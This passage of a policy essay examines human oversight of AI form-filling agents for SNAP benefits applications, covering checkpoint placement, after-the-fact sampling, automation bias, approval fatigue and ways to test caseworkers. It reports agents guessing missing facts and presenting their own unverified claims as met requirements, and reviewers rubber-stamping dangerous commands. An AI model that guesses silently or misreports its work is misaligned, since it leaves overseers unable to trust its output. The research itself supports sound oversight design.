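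Checking all 37 fields just as carefully would correct about 0.77 errors. But if the 30 extra approvals lowered the detection rate below about 74%, checking everything would correct fewer errors than using only the planned checkpoints. The case for using few prompts therefore depends heavily on how quickly attention fades. Nava's conversations with caseworkers make some loss of attention plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

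### Applying the rule to the 40-field household

Under this rule, the agent in the illustration would stop three times.

| When the agent stops | What the caseworker does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before filling in the form | Asks for the mother's 3 missing answers, where she sleeps, who lives with her, and whether her phone number and mailing address still work | She is present, and later answers depend on hers |
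| At the income fields | Asks about the son's wages | The mother's file has no record of them |
| Before submission | Checks the 7 inferred fields against their sources, then goes through all 40 answers with the mother before she signs | Mistakes become harder to undo after this |

The agent would ask about housing and household members no matter how confident it was. Asking would correct the first inference, and the answer about the son would reveal the missing wages. Nava's existing confirmation prompt could then work as intended. These questions should be built into the software's fixed sequence of steps, because an agent may not follow a prompt instruction to ask them.

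The phone number is on the list even though the agent copied it, because SNAP interviews can happen by telephone and a family whose number has changed might miss the call. Reviewers who checked only inferred fields would overlook an outdated number. Showing the age of each record beside its source label would help, because a number confirmed last week is much less likely to be wrong than one from three years ago.

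Asking more questions can also burden the mother. Jillian Hammer, a Nava designer, said in the webinar that staff and leaders in Riverside believe clients "should only have to tell their story once". Repeating details such as where someone slept last night can be painful. That question still seems justified here because the answer affects the family's benefits and can't be determined from the records. For preferred language, a glance at the final review is probably enough.

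The rule still depends on someone knowing which questions belong on the fixed list. An experienced caseworker might think to ask about housing and adult children from the start, while an office using a new form might discover some bad inferences only after they cause trouble. Nava Labs expects that its own list of what needs human input will change as people use the tool with real clients.

### What the pilot has reported

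Nava Labs held an online event about the pilot's results on August 27, 2026, with speakers from Nava and the commission. No figures from the event appear to be public, and the Nava Labs announcement includes no error counts or time savings.

The public evidence is mostly staff opinion. Caseworkers in the 2025 usability tests reported significant time savings, according to Route Fifty. Avila said in March that the tool left more time for talking with clients. Staff cited "strong staff-reported preference and early indications of workflow value" when they asked the commissioners to fund the extension, according to First 5 Riverside County's *Approve Contract with Nava PBC for Form-Filling Agent Pilot* (2026).

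These reports are relevant to Nava's fear that caseworkers would reject a tool with too many prompts. But the reports can't show whether three planned stops catch enough mistakes, because caseworkers wouldn't report errors they didn't notice.

Better numbers may exist, since the commission's contract paid for a structured evaluation by the end of October. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications*, the team's evaluation was to examine accuracy, consistency and appropriate oversight, among other things. The most useful figures for placing checkpoints would be the number of errors in each field and the stop at which someone corrected them. Even a count of how often caseworkers changed the agent's answer to "Homeless?" would help show whether that question needs its own checkpoint.

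## The case for letting the agent run and checking afterwards

Some officials would let agents work without waiting for a person. In a benefits office, the agent would complete each application by itself and staff would check some of them later, as in the last of IMDA's four levels. A household member would still have to sign each SNAP form, but no caseworker would have to review it first.

The usual argument for checking afterwards is that offices don't have enough staff to review every case. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, also criticizes case-by-case review, but his objection is that it can make a bad system look safe. He wants more scrutiny of these systems, so his argument gives little support to an office that only wants to save time.

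### Too few people to review every case

Rudolf Rojas, the USDA program manager, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in government. He wants agents to "do the work, and then report back to us," according to Will. He would limit what agents can access, require good risk management, and rely on continuous monitoring of the agency's networks and tools.

Rojas is also a security lead, and he was talking about government AI generally, not about SNAP applications. The monitoring he described could reveal an agent opening a database it shouldn't, but not an agent wrongly answering "No" to "Homeless?", because that agent would be using the right website in the normal way.

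Other speakers at the conference disagreed with him or emphasized other concerns. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection defended keeping humans in the loop, mostly because of AI's threat to security. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his institute was building rules for data and spending into its AI infrastructure now, because adding them later would be "like herding cats".

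The staff losses behind Rojas's remark reached 21% of the Department of Agriculture's workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026). But checking afterwards needs staff too. The department's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2025) counted 579 departures among the 1,842 employees (31%) of Food, Nutrition, and Consumer Services, the part of USDA that oversees SNAP. *Fraud-prevention work stalled at USDA amid staffing cuts and funding disputes* (Hager, 2026) reported that staffing losses were one reason for slow progress against the theft of SNAP benefits.

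These are also federal jobs, so they are weak evidence about whether a county commission or a charity has enough caseworkers to read a form before a client signs it.

### More requests for the staff who remain

AI may also be giving governments more work. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases in which AI use by the public led to a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service. Nine involve benefits and social protection. In Brazil, for example, some people used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits. Some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

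The evidence that AI caused these surges is suggestive at best. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, signs of a change in demand, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Only 25 cases had figures for volume over time, and some services' volumes began rising before ChatGPT's release. The researchers say their data cannot show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to them. They may also have missed many surges, since they excluded any that nobody had publicly attributed to AI.

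In 87% of the cases, AI wrote text such as a legal complaint and a person handled the rest of the process. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on people's behalf. Officials might not notice if agents did, because a short online form, unlike a 4,000-page letter to a court, looks much the same whether a person or an agent fills it in.

Even if form-filling agents do cause a surge in SNAP applications, the extra work would fall mainly on the state agency, where an eligibility worker still has to interview each new household and decide its case. Skipping the caseworker's review could add to that worker's load. To use invented figures, suppose the review takes seven minutes, and without it an additional one in four applications arrives with a mistake that takes the agency 40 minutes to resolve. Skipping the review would then save the caseworker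 seven minutes per application but add an average of ten minutes to the agency's work.

Agencies might then make applications harder. Governments had already added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases, and Schmitz and colleagues note that these are quick to introduce but tend to deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. An office that submits many unchecked forms could help bring back in-person visits for the families it serves.

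### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues, based on experiments with reviewers, that people often cannot do what these policies expect. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the promise that someone will check its output, then blame the frontline employee when the system hurts someone.

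His remedy would require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the job, and to produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, before anyone uses the system. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

Robodebt shows why public justification should come first. If it had been required before any letters were sent, officials would have had to explain how an average could prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Department lawyers already doubted averaging, so having to defend it seriously in public might well have stopped the scheme.

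For a form-filling agent, the same approach could mean testing it on old applications from homeless households, for which the office already knows the correct answers, before using it with clients. The office would also need evidence that its caseworkers correct the agent's mistakes. But advance tests may miss errors that the office has never thought about. Nava found the mailing-address error because caseworkers looked at an early version's output. Green is also writing about algorithms used in government decisions, and a draft that an eligibility worker will examine probably needs a lighter process.

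Green does not recommend simply removing human oversight. He also criticizes after-the-fact reviews because they put the burden on people the system has already harmed. His work therefore offers only limited support for letting the agent run and checking afterwards.

Green and Rojas agree that busy staff make poor overseers. According to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green made this point about the people who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts, who have many cases and a tight schedule. If there were too few reviewers, Rojas would let the agents work without them. Under Green's approach, an agency that could not staff its promised reviews would have failed to justify using the system.

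### How an office could check afterwards

An office that wanted to check afterwards could start with a random sample of submitted applications. Every application would have a known chance of selection, so the results would give a fair estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. The chance of finding at least one example of a particular error is:

*1 − (1 − share of applications with the error)^number checked*

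Suppose an office files 100 applications a month and 5% of them wrongly say that a homeless family has a home. If staff check 10 a month, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error each month. On average, they would find the first error after two and a half months, and by then the office would have filed about 12 wrong applications. If they check only 2 a month, finding the first error would take about 10 months, and the office would have filed about 50 wrong applications.

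Those figures are right only if the person checking always recognizes the error, which is unlikely if they look only at the client's file. A reliable check would require phoning the family and perhaps an employer. If that takes 90 minutes, checking one application in ten adds an average of nine minutes per application, which is more than a seven-minute conversation with every client before they sign. Checking one in 50 would add less than two minutes per application, but a small office would learn about its errors very slowly.

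Checking a sample afterwards works better for large operations. If an error affects 5% of applications, an agency that files 10,000 a month could check 2% of them and expect to find about 10 examples of the error in the first month. But around 500 families would already have sent in a wrong form.

A risk-based sample can find known problems much faster. For example, the office could pull every application that lists a mailing address but no home address. If 8 of the month's 100 applications fit that description and include all 5 wrong ones, eight phone calls would find every error. But staff have to know what to look for, and they can't use the results to estimate how often the agent errs overall, so the office would still need some random checks.

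Automatic alerts could cover all the applications. If 15% of an office's clients reported being homeless on handwritten forms and only 3% do on forms filled in by the agent, something has probably gone wrong, even though each form looks normal. A small office would need many months of forms before it could trust a difference like that.

Once staff find an error, they have to correct that family's case, fix the agent and look for other families with the same problem. The department running Robodebt failed at the last step because it treated each debt that a tribunal set aside as an isolated mistake.

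### SNAP already checks a sample of its cases

Under eCFR's *Scope and purpose*, every state must regularly review the SNAP cases of households receiving benefits and of households whose benefits the state denied, suspended or ended. The reviews measure errors, help states correct their causes, and determine whether a state owes money for making too many.

eCFR's *Sampling* normally requires a state with at least 60,000 participating households to review 2,400 active cases a year. It can review as few as 1,020 if it promises not to challenge the resulting error rate on the grounds that the sample was too small. The federal government recommends starting at a random point in the caseload and taking every *k*th case after that. In a state with 600,000 households, a monthly sample of 200 would mean every 3,000th case. A household that stayed on SNAP all year would have about a 1 in 250 chance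 of selection.

The state cannot replace a difficult case with an easier one. In Oklahoma, a separate state office draws the sample each month, according to the Oklahoma Department of Human Services' *quality control*. This precaution also makes sense for an office using an AI agent, because neither the vendor nor the manager who bought the tool should choose which applications get checked.

The reviews are thorough. eCFR's *Review of active cases* tells the reviewer to read the case file and then, with few exceptions, interview the household in person. The reviewer finds out who lives in the household, looks at its documents, and contacts outside sources such as banks or employers if the documents aren't enough. In the illustrative household, a reviewer following these instructions would probably discover the missing son and his wages.

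The state must receive a report of every error the reviewer confirms, including those too small to count toward its official error rate, so that it can act on the individual case. Under another eCFR rule, federal reviewers then recheck some of the state's work, with a target of 400 cases in a large state. States have a reason to judge their own work leniently, because they can owe money for errors. In *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023), the federal Food and Nutrition Service proposed changes to the system, citing reviews of the integrity of states' quality control.

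Although SNAP quality control is a good model for sampling, it is a poor precedent for removing the reviewer because eligibility workers have already decided every case in the sample, usually after an interview. The government added quality control on top of those individual checks.

It would also be a poor way to monitor the agent. The reviewer must record whether the state agency or the participant caused each discrepancy, and the regulation has no category for a caseworker's software. If the mother signed a form with the agent's wrong "No" on it, the reviewer would probably attribute the mistake to her, and the office using the agent might never hear about it.

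The sample also excludes applicants who withdrew before the agency decided. If reviewers cannot find a household at its recorded address, they must try at least two other sources, such as the post office, a landlord or relatives. A family that sleeps in its car is harder to find this way than one with a lease, so the reviews may miss some of the people for whom the agent's errors matter most.

### What happens to a wrong application

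Suppose the mother in the illustration signs the form without noticing either mistake, and the agent submits it without a caseworker's review. The eligibility worker might still catch both in the interview. If not, the family's chances of a remedy depend on whether the error was in their favor and who finds it. The table lists two other ways an unreviewed submission could go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Who might notice | What can be undone |
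|---|---|---|
| The form says the family has a home, and the benefit is too small | The mother, if she knows how much she should get | Later payments; earlier ones only in some circumstances |
| The form omits the son's wages, and the benefit is too large | A quality control reviewer, or the agency through wage records | The family has to pay the money back |
| The family cannot prove its address and withdraws | Probably nobody | The family can apply again, but may lose the months in between |
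| The agent sends the mother's details to the wrong organization | The organization that receives them | It can delete the data, but someone may already have read or copied it |

The family has the most trouble when the benefit is too small, because the state may not count the mistake as its own. Connecticut's *When to Restore Underpaid Benefits* includes agency errors, court and hearing decisions, changes in the law and mistakes by the Social Security Administration among the reasons for restoring lost benefits, but not mistakes by the applicant.

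If the state does accept responsibility, it must restore the money without waiting for the family to ask. But the family may have to show that it was eligible in each past month, and under the eCFR rules it counts as ineligible for any month it can't document. Producing those documents could be hard for people who have been living in a car. The state also subtracts any unpaid debt before restoring benefits. So the money the family lost through the false "No" could go toward repaying what it received because the agent left out the son's wages.

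A later payment also can't replace meals the family has already missed. Random samples are unlikely to help this family in time, since most households will never be in one. But the samples could show the office that its agent keeps misreading mailing addresses, so that the next homeless client is asked about housing before signing.

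## Whether reviewers catch the agent's mistakes

Each view of where a person should step in assumes that the person will notice a mistake. In the illustrative household, someone has to notice the false "No" beside "Homeless?", whether it's a caseworker approving all 40 entries, a caseworker reading a shorter list at a checkpoint, or an auditor pulling the form a month later. Recent experiments suggest that people often miss errors like this, and that too many prompts are only part of the reason.

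Nava tried to prevent rubber-stamping by using few prompts, but reviewers can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This can affect even a caseworker who looks at the answer. For example, a caseworker might see a mailing address in the file, find the agent's answer reasonable and move on. Fewer prompts might reduce rubber-stamping, but they would do little to prevent this.

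### The Los Angeles experiment

The most relevant experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested caseworkers using a chatbot, not an agent. Between May and July 2025, the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's version of SNAP. The questions covered mistakes that turn up in SNAP quality control reviews, and two quality control experts confirmed the correct answer to each. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status.

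The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer questions alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. They generated the suggestions beforehand so they could control how many were wrong. Depending on the caseworker, between 24 and 45 of the suggestions were correct (53% to 100%). The researchers asked everyone not to use Google or other tools.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average score |
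|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best suggestions raised scores by 27 percentage points. Even the worst group of chatbots helped a little, mainly because the questions were hard. Guessing would have scored 20–25%.

Caseworkers did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw wrong suggestions, those working alone got 38% right. On the same questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 points to about 20%, which is no better than guessing.

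Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. Accuracy on these fell by about two-thirds, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison included only four easy questions. The drop still suggests that wrong suggestions can lead people to answer incorrectly even when they already know the right answer.

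Nava built the chatbot behind the experiment, and one of its employees is among the researchers. In Nava's own summary, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues write that the chatbot improves accuracy "by an average of 40%". This figure is apparently relative, since the average gain across all the chatbots was 21 percentage points on a base of 49%. An agency that read it as 40 percentage points would expect about twice the real benefit.

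### Too much trust and too little

Caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimate of its accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between more and less accurate chatbots.

The same caseworkers could trust the chatbot both too much and too little because they were a little better than chance at telling its correct suggestions from its wrong ones. If on each question they either copied the suggestion or gave the answer they would have given alone, the scores above imply that they copied about 56% of the correct suggestions and 47% of the wrong ones.

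Gosciak and colleagues use the term "AI underreliance plateau" for the benefit caseworkers miss when they don't follow correct chatbot suggestions. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots scored 76%, but would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot still got only 65% right. The researchers consider underreliance a bigger problem than wrong suggestions because chatbots are likely to keep improving.

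That seems right for a chatbot that gives advice. In the experiment, however, caseworkers had to choose an answer every time, and ignoring the chatbot took no more effort than following it. On a form that an agent has already filled in, the agent's answer stands unless someone changes it. Because accepting an answer would take no work, under-reliance would probably shrink and over-reliance would probably grow.

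Choosing more experienced reviewers might not help much, because years of experience and familiarity with the material were only weakly related to scores. Caseworkers with suggestions also didn't take noticeably longer to consider them. They typically spent 37 seconds on a question, compared with 38 seconds for those without suggestions.

### What the experiment can't tell a benefits office

The experiment's questions tested knowledge of SNAP rules, while many of an agent's errors concern facts about a family. A caseworker who doesn't know the rule on medical travel may not be able to spot bad advice about it, but can check a doubtful answer to "Homeless?" by asking the mother. Participants couldn't question a client, so the experiment may understate what caseworkers can catch when the client is present. It also used the most plausible wrong suggestion available for each question, and some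 of an agent's mistakes will be more obvious.

Other differences could make real reviews worse. Up to 47% of the suggestions some caseworkers saw were wrong. Reviewers have less reason to stay alert when an agent rarely errs, especially if most entries are names and phone numbers.

About 37% of participants failed an attention check, a question that told them to select an answer they would not normally choose. The researchers kept these participants in the main results, partly because caseworkers also get distracted at work. Those who failed the check scored lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

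The participants were also helpers, not the eligibility workers who decide cases. Gosciak and colleagues note that little research has examined how experts in nonprofits or government work with these tools. Government staff may have similar trouble, because the questions reflected mistakes that eligibility workers had made despite having more SNAP training. Michigan's investigators also let through thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed. But neither fact shows how an eligibility worker would respond to an agent's draft.

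### People supervising web agents

Some experiments are closer to form-filling because participants check the work of an agent that uses websites. Most involve technology workers or students, and few include a task that affects anyone besides the participants.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them then reached the right answer. Nava's early agent made the same kind of plausible guess about homelessness.

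The second study compared three ways of summarizing an agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap may not be entirely due to the displays themselves. But participants often explained their misses by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, which can be true even when one step relies on a bad guess.

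For the third study, the researchers built an improved display around the requirements list, with check marks and links to the evidence. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with an ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48.

The published averages imply that this small gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment with the new display, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

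The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own reports, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got one. Source labels on a benefits form might have a similar effect if caseworkers take "copied from a record" to mean "correct".

Reviewers can also do many checks and still skip the one that would reveal a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people reviewed a coding agent's work that contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't do the check that would have revealed a defect with no visible symptoms. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Similarly, confirming the mailing address in a client's file wouldn't help a reviewer verify the agent's answer to "Homeless?".

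*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Oversight improved results partly because participants often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping makes sense on a suspicious shopping site, but a family that needs food assistance loses out if the caseworker abandons its application. Eight participants also said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live browser, and they often missed actions while doing so. Nava's caseworkers may have even less attention to spare because they also have to talk to a client.

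*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 participants supervised an agent on live websites. It compared four strategies that differed in how much users handed over to the agent and how closely they stayed involved. Strategies built around a plan reduced the agent's problematic actions, but they did much less to help people correct those actions once they were visible. This is a reason for a benefits office to settle questions such as who lives in the household before the agent starts typing. The researchers concluded that more human involvement is not enough, and that people also need help recognizing when to use their judgment.

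### How approval turns into a habit

The largest experiment on approval prompts is reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why the company's coding agent would stop asking most users to approve individual actions. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester allowed it.

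Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the commands. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% is the clearest sign that repeated approvals make people less careful, though it may exaggerate the effect. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who click through quickly might reach their 50th prompt sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. And Anthropic was using the results to support a change to its product.

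Before the testers had seen many prompts, they blocked 17% of dangerous commands and allowed the rest. Fatigue can't explain most of those misses, so giving people fewer prompts would not fix most of the problem.

Real users approve 97% of the agent's individual permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most individual requests are presumably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan they can understand than with one command in a long series.

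Approval habits also change with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that this rises above 40% among experienced users, who also interrupt the agent more often (in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users).

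*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this pattern as oversight changing form instead of disappearing. That may be right, but someone who has approved everything in advance can object only by interrupting, and the figures don't show whether these users interrupted at the right moments. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. The Los Angeles results are a reason to worry about that, because confidence there was almost unrelated to accuracy.

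Some prompts are also impossible to answer well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt that shows only "Homeless: No. Approve?" has the same flaw, because it leaves out the mailing address that led to the answer.

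Reviewers might also get worse at catching mistakes over the longer term. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. For example, a caseworker who has stopped filling in forms by hand may forget to ask about adult children. Their evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work, and nobody seems to have followed caseworkers for long enough to see whether this happens to them. Their suggested remedies include training people to recognize fatigue and rotating reviewers so that nobody does the job for too long.

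### Whether more prompts would help

More frequent checks can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did the tasks twice, once checking only at the end and once with extra checkpoints along the way.

The researchers chose the checkpoints with a formula that minimizes the expected time for the whole task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. In the shopping task, *p* was 87.5% and there were eight steps, so about one run in three would be free of errors. When a run goes wrong, the user has to find the first bad step, correct it and wait while the agent repeats the later steps. An earlier check takes a few seconds but leaves fewer steps to search and repeat.

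The extra checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task, but added 4.5% when it came late. This supports asking the mother who lives with her before the agent reaches the income fields.

But the formula assumes that a person who checks will always find the error, so we can't use it to tell whether people miss fewer errors when there are more checks. Participants spent 38% less time on each check when there were more checks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to having fewer steps to review each time. That is plausible, but time measurements alone can't rule out that people also looked less carefully.

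In the earlier example with invented numbers, checking all 37 fields catches fewer errors than checking only the 7 inferred ones if fatigue lowers the detection rate from 90% to below about 74%, a relative drop of 18%. The refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 70% after 50 prompts. If caseworkers' detection rate fell even a third as much, checking all 37 fields would be the worse choice in that example.

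The Los Angeles caseworkers who saw suggestions, however, became slightly more accurate over the 45 questions, even as they answered faster. Every question was different and required them to choose an answer, which may have kept them thinking. Approving the thirtieth correct phone number or date of birth is duller. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a tired reviewer too many requests can make an agent less safe, which seems likely for this kind of approval.

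There is good evidence that early checks save time and some evidence that long runs of similar prompts make people careless, but little evidence that more approvals catch more errors. What the prompt asks for probably matters more than how often it appears. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. A caseworker who asks the mother where she slept before seeing the agent's "No" avoids this bias and learns the right answer.

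### A trial for benefits forms

A trial could settle the question by separately varying the number of prompts and what they ask for. Caseworkers would complete applications for invented families and could question actors playing the clients. The researchers would know every correct answer and plant realistic errors, such as a missing adult son, a false "No" beside "Homeless?" or an old phone number. Many forms would contain no errors.

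Each caseworker would be randomly assigned to one of three versions of the tool. The first would stop only for a final review, the second would add a few planned checkpoints, and the third would require approval of every entry. On a random half of each caseworker's forms, the tool would show the agent's answers to important questions and ask for approval. On the other half, it would hide those answers until the caseworker had entered their own.

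The main result would be the share of planted errors that caseworkers corrected before the client signed. A caseworker who rejected every draft would catch every error without helping any clients, so the researchers should also count correct answers that caseworkers changed to wrong ones, applications they abandoned and the minutes they spent.

The trial would need to last several weeks, because habits take time to form. It would also need a realistic error rate. At the 0.85 errors per form in the earlier example, 12 applications would contain about 10 errors.

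If some caseworkers are moderately better reviewers than others, the trial would need about 73 caseworkers per version, or 219 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 50% of errors and catching 60%. Detecting the gap between 90% and 74% would take about 17 per version, or 51 in all. The Los Angeles experiment recruited 125 caseworkers, so the smaller trial is feasible, but the 20 staff in Riverside's pilot would be too few for either.

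## How user competency is measured

A trial like that would show how well caseworkers catch errors on average, but an office that uses an agent also has to know whether its own caseworkers can catch them. The most direct test is to give those caseworkers practice applications with known mistakes and count how many they correct.

A competent caseworker, in this sense, can do four things:

- apply the program's rules without help, such as the rule that puts a 20-year-old son in his mother's SNAP household
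- find and correct the agent's errors
- leave the agent's correct entries alone
- stop the agent when it goes wrong partway through, for example by opening another client's record

Knowing the program rules, catching the agent's errors and leaving its correct answers alone are skills that don't always go together. A caseworker who knows every SNAP rule may still accept a false "No" to the question "Homeless?" on a draft application. A more suspicious colleague might catch that error but also change a date of birth that was right.

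### Why easier measures fall short

Course attendance, satisfaction, experience and confidence are easier to record than competency, but they do not measure it directly. Attendance shows only that someone took the course, and a caseworker may be satisfied with an agent because it saves time, even if its answers are wrong. In the Los Angeles experiment, years of experience were only weakly related to scores.

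Users' confidence is also a poor measure of their competency. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who supervised a coding agent, left 43 hidden defects unfixed. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers showed them their results halfway through, but their average confidence on tasks with hidden defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

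Skill in the underlying work seemed to matter. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A benefits office should therefore probably care more about whether a caseworker knows SNAP than whether they have used AI agents before.

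Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed another, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they fixed the defect, and only one said the opposite. But people who generally rated themselves as very thorough did not check more than others, so an office couldn't use these ratings to rank its staff.

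### Testing knowledge of the rules

For SNAP in California, an office could start with the 770 multiple-choice questions that Gosciak and colleagues wrote for their experiment and plan to publish. Caseworkers would answer without the agent's help, so that the test measures what they know.

Caseworkers working alone averaged only 49% in the experiment, so a pass mark of 80% would probably fail most of them. Only 25 of the 770 questions have a correct answer that depends on a particular combination of client details. Caseworkers found these questions harder, and they are closer to the work of filling in a form, so an office might want to write more of them. It would also have to keep the answers current. A recent federal law, for example, ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrants, including refugees.

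A single score can misrepresent a caseworker's competency when the caseworker can see the agent's answers. In Los Angeles, caseworkers who thought their chatbot was accurate scored higher than those who doubted it, even though these beliefs were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy. The caseworkers who trusted it probably followed its answers more often. Similarly, a caseworker who accepted every entry on a 40-field form with two errors would get 95% of the fields right without reading any of them.

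### Planting errors in practice cases

A better test counts errors and correct entries separately. An office can run a small version of the trial outlined above, in which a colleague plays the client and the drafts contain planted mistakes of the kind the office's own agent makes. As in that trial, some drafts should contain no mistakes, so that caseworkers can't assume every draft has one.

The test measures the caseworker's detection rate for the planted errors and the wrongful-change rate, which is the share of correct entries that the caseworker changes to wrong ones.

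Whether a caseworker passes can depend on which errors the test includes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not seen in their pilot. An office should give everyone a similar mix of errors and report scores for each type separately. Otherwise, a caseworker could score well by spotting misspelled names while missing every wrong answer about housing.

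It also helps to record where each review failed. The same researchers did this for 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects:

| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was from checking anything at all to checking something relevant. On a benefits form, a caseworker who never asks the mother where she slept needs different training from one who hears "in the car" and leaves the form's answer as "No".

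People may also do better in a test than at work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that a test with many errors packed into an hour could overstate how alert a caseworker will be in everyday work.

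Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice with feedback may therefore be good training, although one participant said the results made them suspect a trap. An office could find out whether the improvement lasts by giving caseworkers an occasional practice case over the following months. Planting errors in real clients' applications would be more realistic, but an error that both the caseworker and the office missed could cost a family money.

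### When review makes a form worse

Suppose a share *e* of the agent's entries are wrong before review. A reviewer with detection rate *d* leaves *e*(1 − *d*) of them uncorrected. If the reviewer's wrongful-change rate is *f*, they also turn (1 − *e*)*f* of the entries from right to wrong. Adding the two gives:

*error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f*

If an agent gets 5% of entries wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors but introduces errors into 1% of the correct entries, then 1% + 0.95% = 1.95% of entries are wrong after review, less than half the original rate.

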